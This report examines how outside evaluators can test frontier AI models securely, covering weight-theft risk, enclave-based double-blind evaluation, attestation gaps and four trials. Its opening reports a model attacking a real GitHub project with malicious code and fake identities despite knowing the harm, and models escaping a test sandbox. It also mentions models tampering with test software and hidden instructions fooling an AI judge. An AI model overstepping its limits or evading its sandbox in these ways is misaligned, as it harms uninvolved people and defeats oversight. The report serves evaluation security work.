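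A government evaluator, the UK's AISI, had a similar problem in July when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After several failures, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI later repeated the situation and told the model that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. The model often acknowledged the possible harm and continued anyway. Anthropic replayed the test from one point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

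AISI ran this test, so an evaluator was again part of the cause, but no report suggests that anyone took the weights. Security clearances would not have prevented the attack, because no staff member acted dishonestly. Isolation does not always work either. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

Anthropic halted its cyber tests after finding its own incidents, and stricter rules for such tests are reasonable. The incidents are a much weaker reason to refuse other kinds of access. An evaluator who reads a model's activations while it answers questions doesn't need to give it hacking tools or a network connection.

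### How much risk five evaluators add

The theft argument depends on how much risk evaluators add to the risk a developer already faces. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of having its model weights stolen, and it admits five evaluators, each of which adds an independent 1% chance of a compromise that leads to the weights. The chance that nothing goes wrong is 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 85.6%, so the yearly risk of theft rises from 10% to about 14.4%.

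These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. But changing the assumptions shows which ones matter.

| Assumption | Yearly chance of losing the weights |
|---|---|
| No evaluators | 10% |
| Five evaluators at 1% each, all independent | 14.4% |
| One shared weakness exposes all five evaluators or none | 10.9% |
| Independent, but only one compromise in ten leads to the weights | 10.4% |
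| No evaluator's account can lead to the weights | 10% |
| Five evaluators at 5% each, all independent | 30.4% |

Assuming independence gives close to the highest possible risk for these figures. The maximum is 15%, which would require that no two compromises ever happen in the same year. In practice they may overlap, because five evaluators might all use the same faulty software, or a state that can break into an evaluator might already be able to break into the developer. Overlap lowers the chance of at least one theft, but it also means several protections can fail together.

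Evaluators could also raise or lower the developer's own 10% risk. An attacker might learn something from one company that helps him break into another, as the Mythos group reportedly did with the details from Mercor. But outside testers might also find security flaws for the developer to fix. In this example, they would have to cut the developer's own risk from 10% to about 5.4% to offset the risk they add. That would be a lot to expect of people who test only the model, though a specialist security team might manage it.

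The access each account has matters just as much. If an account connects only to a well-built interface, someone who steals its login may have no route to the weights but can still misuse the model. If five accounts each have an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that an attacker gets into at least one is 4.9%. A developer can reduce the damage by limiting how long each account works and by turning the filters back on whenever a test doesn't need them off.

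### Comparison with staff, contractors and cloud providers

Evaluators join many other people who already have access. A cloud provider's staff, for example, may run the computers that hold the weights. Hurel and colleagues rated the risk from this kind of access as high, both for stolen logins and for permissions that outlast their purpose, because such access is the hardest to detect and revoke. They considered only evaluators, but their reasoning also applies to a provider's staff. An evaluator who only sends prompts through an interface does not have this kind of access.

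Employees can also reach secrets that evaluators usually can't. In 2025, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software in its AI data centres. The RUSI study found too little detail to tell whether the theft had allowed anyone to replicate a model. A hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Companies also expose information by mistake. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* describes how Anthropic exposed part of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

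Contractors have also caused leaks. One left a folder open to the public that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, though Hurel and colleagues cite no evidence that anyone misused it. Business customers add more accounts that could be stolen. SiliconANGLE counted eight named companies and about 40 other organisations among those offered Mythos Preview to secure their own systems, whereas nine groups had tested GPT-5. If each organisation's login was equally easy to steal, these customers would have added about five times as much risk of account misuse as the nine groups.

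Attackers may not need to go through any of these groups. In October 2026, security researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), published by the news aggregator AiSeek. The researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including messages between staff. Anthropic said they did not access model weights or source code, and that it closed the route the day they reported it.

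These cases can't show whether an evaluator is riskier than an employee, because there are far more employees, contractors and customers than evaluators. A small evaluator may have weaker security than the developer but also have much less access. Giving its staff the same access as the developer's staff would remove that advantage.

There is no publicly known case of a frontier model's weights being stolen through a professional evaluator. But companies don't have to report every theft, and Hurel and colleagues note that public information about incidents is limited. Evaluators have also rarely had white-box access to closed models, so few of their accounts could have led a thief to the weights. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence that the limited access evaluators have usually had is safe, but little evidence about how safe deeper access would be.

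## How confidential computing would protect both sides of a test

Confidential computing could stop a thief with an evaluator's login from taking the developer's model weights, and stop the developer from seeing the evaluator's questions. The model processes the questions inside a hardware enclave, an area of memory that even the machine's operator can't access. A test in which neither side can see the other's secrets is called a double-blind evaluation.

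Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before calculating with it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that enclaves divide this control among three parties. A cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

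### One test, step by step

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about biological weapons, a developer has an unreleased model, and a cloud company owns the machine that will run the test. The steps below follow *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mainly by Google and OpenMined staff. The method of releasing keys comes from *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), which describes how to run a model without exposing its weights or its users' data.

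1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key that encrypts the enclave's memory, and it disables debugging tools that could show what is happening inside. The party that pays can also switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
2. The hardware measures the software. Before each layer starts, from the firmware up to the test program, the layer below computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
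3. The chip signs these fingerprints with a private key derived from secrets burned into it at the factory. This signed report is the attestation. It includes a temporary public key that the enclave has just created, so data encrypted with that key can be read only inside this enclave.
4. The developer and the evaluator each check the report. They confirm that a genuine chip signed it, that it contains a random number they have just sent (so it can't be an old report), and that the fingerprints match the software they agreed on.
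5. Each party's keyserver, a computer that guards its decryption keys, makes the same checks. It then encrypts the key to the weights or the questions with the enclave's public key and sends it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions in its protected memory. Once both parties have approved the test code, the model answers the questions.
7. Only the agreed result leaves, for example a score for each type of question. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

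| | Developer | Evaluator | Cloud operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Already has them | Never sees them | Sees only encrypted data |
| Test questions | Never sees them | Already has them | Sees only encrypted data |
| Model's answers | Only if both parties agree | Only if both parties agree | Sees only encrypted data |
| Final score | If the agreement says so | If the agreement says so | Sees only encrypted data |
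| General enclave software | Can inspect it | Can inspect it | Can inspect it |
| The other side's test code | Everything except permitted redactions | Everything except permitted redactions | Sees only encrypted data |
| When the test ran and how much data moved | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fingerprint is useful only if the parties know which software it stands for. If the developer builds the enclave program alone, it could add a hidden way to copy the questions. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file and therefore the same fingerprint. An evaluator without the skills to do this can rely on somebody else, and Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who publishes a mismatch would expose a program that differs from the published code.

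The test code is harder to check because both sides may have secrets in it. A developer's code can reveal the model's design, and an evaluator's can reveal her method. Trask and colleagues let each side hide the sensitive parts, as long as those parts call only functions on an approved list. A hidden section could multiply two tables of numbers, for example, but couldn't open a network connection. The other side then knows that the hidden code can't send anything out, without knowing what it calculates. This approach requires the developer to build its model from standard open-source functions, which Google judged too much work for its first test.

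The keyserver needs as much protection as the enclave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, if a developer uses its cloud provider's key service, an attacker who takes over its administrator account can edit the rules for releasing keys and steal the weights without breaking into the enclave. A developer can run its own keyserver, but then has to build it securely and keep the rules up to date, because an attacker could start an old enclave with a known flaw and use it to request the keys.

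### From the processor to the accelerator

Large AI models run mostly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from a computer's main processor. An enclave on the main processor is therefore not enough to protect the weights, because they have to leave it to reach the accelerator.

The best solution is an accelerator with its own enclave. The main processor can pass along encrypted data that only the accelerator can read, or it can decrypt the data in its own enclave and re-encrypt it for the accelerator. Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing in this way. But Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, warn that the H100 and H200 can't keep data confidential within their own memory or guarantee that nothing remains there after a job. Operators have to isolate the machines and turn them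 off and on between uses.

If an accelerator has no enclave, the operator can attach it to the main processor's enclave and block all other programs from using the accelerator. Data then travels unencrypted between the two chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this method "is not airtight".

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design the company was developing for accelerators that lack full support for confidential computing. A small program called a loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, and the rest of the system can only send it requests. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and an internal server has signed. Anthropic still had to rely on its cloud providers for the physical security of the machines and for the software that separates one customer's work from another's.

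This design would make it much harder for an outsider or a rogue employee to copy the weights, but it wouldn't automatically protect an evaluator's secrets. If she wanted to run her own analysis program, Anthropic's engineers would have to read it before the loader accepted it. Anthropic was also considering keyservers run by independent parties, which could let an evaluator control the encryption key for her own questions. Anthropic described all of this as early research.

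#### Models that need many accelerators

A frontier model may not fit on one accelerator, in which case each accelerator holds part of the model and passes activations to the others. Every accelerator and connection then needs protection, because a single compromised device could read whatever passes through it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the connections between accelerators out of their paper.

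NVIDIA says its Blackwell generation can protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the links between them. If each GPU has 192 gigabytes of memory, eight together have about 1.5 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters would fit with room for its working data at one byte per parameter, but at two bytes it would need 2 terabytes for the parameters alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have up to a few trillion parameters, so some would need more than eight GPUs.

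Nvidia has since extended the technology to whole racks. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, announced a talk on the company's method for its Vera Rubin racks. The challenges it listed include attesting dozens of GPUs, main processors and network switches as one trusted system. Trask and colleagues also treat large clusters as future work. Confidential computing therefore seems ready for models that fit on one well-equipped machine, but there is less reason to assume it works for the largest ones.

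#### Developers that make their own chips

A chip's maker vouches that the chip's signatures are genuine. If the developer designs the accelerator, the developer is vouching for the hardware that is supposed to hide the evaluator's questions from it. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude. That gives an evaluator little assurance if the developer is both the cloud operator and the chip maker.

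Google, for example, makes its own AI chips and runs a cloud business. The test that Trask and colleagues describe used Intel and Nvidia hardware, so Google didn't fill all three roles. A developer that wanted to test a model on its own chips could let an independent laboratory inspect the chips and oversee the keys that certify them, but the developer would have to trust the laboratory with some of its hardware secrets.

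### Reading internals through a governed exit

The steps above suit a test that needs only the model's answers to questions. But Apollo wants to read the model's activations, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly left interpretability research out of their paper. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tries to fill this gap by proposing "de facto glass-box" access, in which the evaluator can study the model's internal signals but can't see the weights.

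The design has three layers. An enclave holds the model and proves what software is running. Inside the enclave, a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator's program signals to analyse. Anything the evaluator takes out must pass through a controlled exit that limits how much an attacker could extract. The paper also offers three ways to arrange the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties, so a developer who rejects one may accept another.

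A similar design comes from Pour Demain, a policy organisation. According to Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential-computing services, it would let evaluators do four things:

- record activations while the model works;
- change the activations and see how the answers change;
- see which of the model's specialised parts, or "experts", handle each token;
- compute gradients for changes to the input.

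These operations would cover much of what Apollo asked for, but not fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator chooses, which is part of AL3. Testers who suspect that training has hidden dangerous knowledge rather than removed it would therefore need a separate arrangement.

The ICML paper calls the underlying confidential computing "production-ready", though that is too generous for models spread over many accelerators or running on chips without enclaves. It says the instrumentation layer is a concrete design that engineers still have to build and test, and recommends a small pilot facility. Tinfoil reports that Pour Demain has shown that an interpretability tool from the UK's AISI can run in Tinfoil's containers, so engineers may be able to adapt existing tools for part of this layer.

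*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place. Developers may close part of this gap for their own security. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for weights that need SL4 or SL5, with a key created and kept inside the enclave and with audited, signed code. At those levels, a developer might block its own staff from reading the weights directly. Evaluators could then use the same protected system as employees, if the developer built in the functions evaluators need.

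### What attestation doesn't prove

**The tested model may not be the deployed one.** Attestation identifies the software running in the enclave. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, that software is a general loader that works with many models and receives the weights as data, so attestation doesn't identify the weights. A developer could load an unusually cautious model for the test, and the attestation would still be valid. To prevent this, the test program could compute a fingerprint of the weights and include it in the signed result.

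Someone would still have to compare that fingerprint with the model customers use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed results in a public registry so that users can check that they are using the audited model. This works only if the service also proves which weights it runs. The same weights can behave differently with another system prompt or filter, so the fingerprint should cover those too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests going further and building devices that could prove a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training.

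**Data may still leak.** Attestation shows that the agreed filter ran, but not that it was well designed. Suppose the filter allows only a whole-number score from 0 to 100. With 101 possible results, a single run always releases less than 7 bits of information, but a dishonest evaluator could learn more by repeating the test thousands of times. Even one bit can matter if it reveals something valuable, such as whether the model uses a particular training method. The parties therefore have to agree on how often the test may run as well as what each result may contain. A programming error elsewhere in the enclave could also let data bypass the filter.

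**The chip maker's keys may not be safe.** Anyone who steals the keys that certify genuine chips can forge an attestation for any software. The parties also have to trust the chip's lowest layers of software, which the maker keeps secret. *Double Blind Evals* argues that this is tolerable because every customer gets the same layers, so a cloud operator can't change them to target one user. Outsiders can check little of Nvidia's system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only one component, the software module that connects the GPU to the operating system, was open source, and had to infer how some of the others worked.

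*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the AI risk research institute MIRI, describes the benefit of attestation as getting information from the chip itself instead of from its operator. This is an improvement for an evaluator who would otherwise have only a developer's promise not to store her questions, although the information is only as reliable as the chip.

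### Physical attacks and who owns the machine

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD enclaves. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the stolen keys could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, so a workload could appear protected when it wasn't. Two attacks published shortly before affected machines with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that, for one of these, the researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates couldn't fix the problem.

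The chip makers didn't dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fixes because it also considers these attacks out of scope. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against.

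How much this matters depends on who can get at the machine.

| Who owns the machine | Who has most to fear from a physical attack | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The evaluator | The developer reads the questions, or forges an attestation for a test that never ran as agreed |
| The evaluator | The developer | The evaluator, or a thief in her building, copies the weights |
| An independent cloud company | Both | The company's staff or an intruder read either side's secrets |

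A developer that tests its model in its own data centre takes no new risk with its weights, since it already has them. The evaluator takes all the risk, because a forged attestation could expose her questions and she might also publish a false score. The developer would be right to refuse to run the test on the evaluator's own machine, because an enclave there can't yet replace trust in her and in the security of her building.

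An independent data centre with guards, cameras and escorted visits is the most sensible choice for both sides. An attacker could still extract a key from a chip they own elsewhere and use it to impersonate a protected machine, so the parties should accept attestations only from specific machines that they know are under guard.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes the opposite assumption, that the parties may never trust the same chip. It requires guards, inspections and access controls. Small, simple devices handle the security-critical tasks, such as comparing results and controlling what information leaves, while ordinary chips do the heavy calculations. This design could suit rival countries. A developer and an evaluator who already have a contract would probably need only an enclave in a guarded building, and they could start with equipment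 they can rent today.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model gave certain answers, without revealing the model's weights. The evaluator wouldn't have to trust a chip or its maker, so physical attacks on enclaves wouldn't matter.

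The problem is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof, which Shumailov and colleagues explain grows with the size of the calculation. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token performs roughly two trillion arithmetic operations per token. If it answers 500 questions with 1,000 tokens each, the proof has to cover about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and proving an operation takes more work than performing it. Shumailov and colleagues give no measurements for a model of that size, but they expect such methods to become infeasible as calculations grow larger and less structured.

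These proofs also protect only one side, because the developer runs the model and produces the proof, so it has to see the questions. Secure multi-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data, would protect both sides, but its overhead also grows with the size of the calculation. Running the model on encrypted data isn't practical yet either. For now, zero-knowledge proofs look more useful for small claims, such as showing that a score follows from a set of recorded answers, than for the whole test.

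### An AI system as the intermediary

Two parties could also let an AI model see their secrets and report only the kind of answer they agreed on. Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google, give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores private data safely. The regulator and the company choose a model and a prompt together. The model reads the company's code, can answer only "yes" or "no", and keeps no memory of what it has read.

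This method can answer questions that are too vague for a mathematical proof, but its guarantees are weaker. The parties have to trust that the model is competent and unbiased, and Shumailov and colleagues say the conditions for this can only partly be met today. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, to check solutions to a simple colouring puzzle. It was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct solutions. It succeeded more often when it wrote a program to check them, which suggests using AI for judgements about messy evidence and ordinary software for exact checks.

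*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a working prototype in which an open-weight model runs inside an enclave and follows a plan that both parties have signed. The plan can limit the output to one bit, a yes or no. For example, if an auditor asked every week whether a developer had trained its model on the model's written reasoning, the developer would reveal at most 52 bits a year, far less than if it opened its training records to an outsider.

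Using an open-weight model makes the system easier to trust but also easier to fool, because either party can download the same model and practise until it finds a hidden instruction that produces the answer it wants. The prototype's designers suggest looking for such instructions in the data and penalising anyone caught using them. A commenter proposed a majority vote among five closed models from different countries, which would make practising harder but require the parties to trust models they can't inspect.

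The box also has access only to what the parties put into it, so a developer could submit clean records and train on forbidden data elsewhere. To guard against this, under the proposal a human evaluator would first work inside the company, decide which questions to ask, and connect the box to the real systems, then return regularly to check that it is still connected.

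## What trials of enclave-based evaluation have shown

Between 2024 and 2026, four teams tested AI models inside enclaves. Only the team that tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had both a secret model and secret questions to protect. The others used public models, which let them practise the procedure or measure its overhead without risking anyone's secrets.

### The 2024 pilot

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial in which OpenMined worked with staff from the UK's AISI and Anthropic to find out whether two organisations could agree on an evaluation without showing each other their material. GPT-2, an old and freely available model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, replaced AISI's confidential questions. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's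 Azure cloud.

The pilot used the same code-submission method as OpenMined's work with social media companies. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the questions. After both organisations approved the code, the enclave fetched the model and the questions, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, though Beers and Toner give a much looser figure of "under two hours". Moving the data and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The human steps took far longer than the computing, and Trask and colleagues conclude that future work should shorten the approval process.

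A real test would probably need much more discussion than the pilot's 27 minutes, because the pilot used GPT-2, which no company has to worry about exposing. The team also planned to measure how long each organisation took to get internal permission for the pilot, but published no figure, though it could have been the most useful one for a developer with a release date to meet.

The pilot didn't hide everything a real test would have to hide. Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's architecture. Participants also found the process too technical and wanted something as simple as the lock icon browsers show for secure websites.

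### A prototype without a GPU

*Attestable Audits* describes a prototype that four Cambridge researchers built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors and no GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They compressed the model's weights to four bits each to save memory.

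The model generated 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and 202 on a GPU without an enclave. The enclave therefore slowed the model by about 10%, while the lack of a GPU slowed it by a factor of about 100. At these speeds, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take three days in the enclave and 41 minutes on the GPU.

The paper lists prices for 100,000 tokens of $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a processor without one and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as the unprotected processor and 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio of the unprotected processor's price to the GPU's.

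Compression also affected the results. The model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU, which could also handle longer inputs. The researchers' design can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. A regulator would still need evidence that a fault in the original would show up in the compressed version.

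Amazon both supplied the enclave technology and ran the cloud. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on several companies' enclaves, so that people can choose which result to trust. This would make it harder to fake a result but easier to steal the secrets, because a thief would need to break into only one enclave.

### The cost of protection on a GPU

GPUs with their own enclaves avoid most of this slowdown. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, reports less than 1% extra delay on an H100 with a 32-billion-parameter model and long inputs. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports a single-digit percentage overhead for an 8-billion-parameter model, but this figure includes only the overhead from its own software, not from the protected hardware it runs on.

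Public measurements for larger systems are scarce. Before publishing its own benchmarks in June 2026, Tinfoil looked for earlier ones. For systems with several Nvidia Hopper GPUs, it found only one paper, which used emulated drivers. It found none for the newer Blackwell chips.

Pour Demain's 2026 trial used a larger model and allowed deeper access to it. The trial ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs and used a tool from the UK's AISI to read the model's activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, the vendor of the enclave software, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) that confidential computing added 33% to 38% to the running time.

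Most of the slowdown came from the way the tool copies activations. A GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the processor for each token. To save time, the software records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so it turns the recording off. The processor then sends every instruction separately, and the enclave's encryption slows each exchange.

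| Set-up | Time without enclave | Time with enclave | Added by enclave | Added for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, with recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| Recording off, activations read | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The range of 33% to 38% seems to combine two models, with GLM-5.1 at the lower end, judging by the separate figures for GLM-5.1. The times in seconds seem to belong to the other model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name.

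Reading that model's activations in an enclave took 4.9 times as long as ordinary use without one. But most of that increase came from turning off the recording, which an evaluator using this tool would have to do anyway. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version could keep the recording for layers the evaluator isn't reading.

Evaluators can tolerate a third more computing time in exchange for access they couldn't otherwise get. A nine-hour test would take twelve. The trial provides less evidence about security, because anyone can download GLM-5.1, so no developer had secret weights at risk. The account also describes encryption between the processor and the GPUs but not between GPUs.

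### The double-blind tests of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests in which it had tried to keep both the model and the questions secret. Its partners were AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined and MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, which tests how models respond to dangerous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. AVERI drew on a reserve of prompts that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

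Trask and colleagues describe AVERI's test in the joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals*. The test ran on one H100 and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Google sent the weights into the enclave, where Google's server software ran the model and OpenMined's software managed the approvals. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff judged. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either test.

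In the framework's general design, the evaluator receives only overall scores, but AVERI received the model's answers. It therefore had much the same access as an API customer, except that Google wasn't supposed to see the questions. The report doesn't mention an unfiltered version of the model, access to its reasoning or any use of its activations. Even AL1, the lowest of the three access levels, includes a version that hasn't been trained to refuse.

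The main benefit was that AVERI could use its prompts with less risk that they would leak into Google's training data. Such leaks seem to be common. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. If the enclave worked as intended, AVERI could reuse the same prompts to test the next Gemini model.

The report gives no scores, number of prompts, running time or hours of work. Its overhead figure of "less than 5%" comes from an Nvidia article, not from a measurement during the tests. The team says that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, but the only evidence it cites is the 2024 pilot. A developer can't tell from the report whether the procedure would add two days or two months to a release.

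Without scores, outsiders also can't judge whether the model in the enclave behaved like the one customers use. AVERI could check by running some of AILuminate's public practice prompts both in the enclave and through the API. Answers would vary a little by chance, but a large difference in the rate of harmful answers would suggest that the models or their filters differed.

### What the evaluators had to trust

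The announcement says without qualification that Google cannot see an evaluator's prompts, but the joint report is more cautious. Google hadn't rebuilt Gemini from open-source functions, so AVERI could neither inspect all the code in the enclave nor confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Google told AVERI about this gap, and AVERI accepted it.

Outsiders also couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. The source code is open and an outside party has validated the build process, which makes a hidden change less likely. But the enclave ran on Google's machine, and a Google service signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI relied on Google to confirm what was running.

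Google developed the model, wrote the code that AVERI couldn't inspect, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. Only the chips came from other companies. A dishonest company in Google's position might have been able to copy the prompts. There is no sign that Google did so, and it would have risked a scandal to gain only the answers to one safety benchmark.

The set-up offers much better protection against accidents, such as a forgotten log of prompts that ends up in a training set. That may be enough for a routine benchmark, but not for an evaluator who suspects the developer of cheating or whose questions could help someone build a weapon.

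The 2024 pilot spread trust across more parties, even though it had nothing secret to protect. Microsoft ran the cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia both checked the attestation, so Anthropic controlled neither. Trask and colleagues noted at the time that anyone could run the service that checks attestations. Google could repeat its test in another company's cloud, with a checker that AVERI chose. This would put Google's weights at greater risk, so its willingness to run the test with an unreleased model would show how much it trusts the technology.

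The partners also had ties to one another. The joint report lists its first author, Andrew Trask, under both Google and OpenMined, and Google was an early funder of OpenMined's software. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* names Google, Google DeepMind and AVERI among the members of its AI risk working group, although the joint report says the group didn't share the prompts broadly with its members. AVERI also isn't a regular testing company; in *The Launch of AVERI*, its founder, Brundage, calls it an action-oriented think tank that isn't "trying to be the auditors exactly". These ties don't invalidate the tests, but a team with no stake in the technology should repeat them.

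### What nobody has tried

The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, older model, rather than a current flagship. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* dates from July 2025, more than a year before the tests were announced, and by then Google had released a newer small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can have at most about 80 billion parameters at one byte each. GLM-5.1 is more than nine times that size. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that when a model is spread over many GPUs, the timing of messages between them could reveal details of its design.

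**Long tasks with tools.** AVERI and Singapore's institute used fixed prompts, which are the easiest test to run in an enclave because the model only reads and writes text. An agent that looks for security flaws needs other computers to attack, so the evaluator would have to put a simulated network inside the enclave or open a connection to one outside. The evaluator would also want to change the test as results came in. If each change needed 27 minutes of discussion, as in the 2024 pilot, 20 changes would take nine hours. The parties could avoid this by approving a program that accepts new prompts without further review, but they would then know less about what the program might do.

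An enclave probably would not stop immediately if a model tampered with its own test software. Trask and colleagues speculate that it would, because the software's fingerprint would no longer match. But by their account, the hardware takes the fingerprint when the software loads, and an administrator who logged in later could change the code after the enclave had signed it. A model that found a flaw in the running program might do the same, and evaluators would still need a monitor to catch it.

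Nobody has yet used an enclave to let outside evaluators read the activations of a closed model. Pour Demain's team read the activations of a model that anyone can download, while Google protected a closed model but gave evaluators only its answers. To combine the two approaches, a developer would have to decide which activations could leave the enclave, and neither trial had to test that decision on secret weights.

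**Classified questions.** A government has already taken part in a double-blind test, since Singapore's institute is a government body. Its prompts were private, but the report doesn't describe any as classified. An agency with secret knowledge of nuclear weapons would be very unlikely to accept code it couldn't inspect, running on a machine that the developer's parent company operated and vouched for. It might prefer to test the model in its own secure building, but the developer would then have more reason to worry about the security of the weights.

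Government tests that are less secret may be a better place to start. In October 2026, Scale AI and the renamed CAISI introduced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that they keep private so developers can't train on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale has already tested about 30 frontier models with it. If Scale used the developers' ordinary interfaces, those developers have already received the questions. An enclave could protect a new set of questions without classified hardware.

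Keeping test questions secret in an enclave removes only one reason to doubt a score, and even a perfect enclave can't make a poor test informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings where researchers tested the model.

No other frontier developer is known to have run a double-blind test on one of its own closed models. Anthropic helped with the 2024 pilot and has since co-written a design for confidential inference, but that work was not a trial. Meta worked with Tinfoil to measure how much enclaves slow down its Llama models, not to trial outside testing. In September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR mentions no commitment to use enclaves.

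The table compares the four trials.

| | 2024 pilot | *Attestable Audits* | Pour Demain, 2026 | Gemini tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Hardware | One H100 enclave on Azure | Amazon enclave without a GPU | Eight H200s | One H100 in Google's cloud |
| Test | Five public biology questions | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Reading activations | Private prompts about harmful content |
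| Parties | OpenMined, staff of UK AISI and Anthropic | Cambridge researchers | Pour Demain, with Tinfoil's software | Google, OpenMined, MLCommons, AVERI, Singapore's institute |
| Real secrets | None | None | No secret weights | Model and prompts |
| Result | 28 minutes in all, about one of them computing | 10% slower than the same processor; about 100 times slower than a GPU | 33% to 38% more time | Completed; no scores or labour published |
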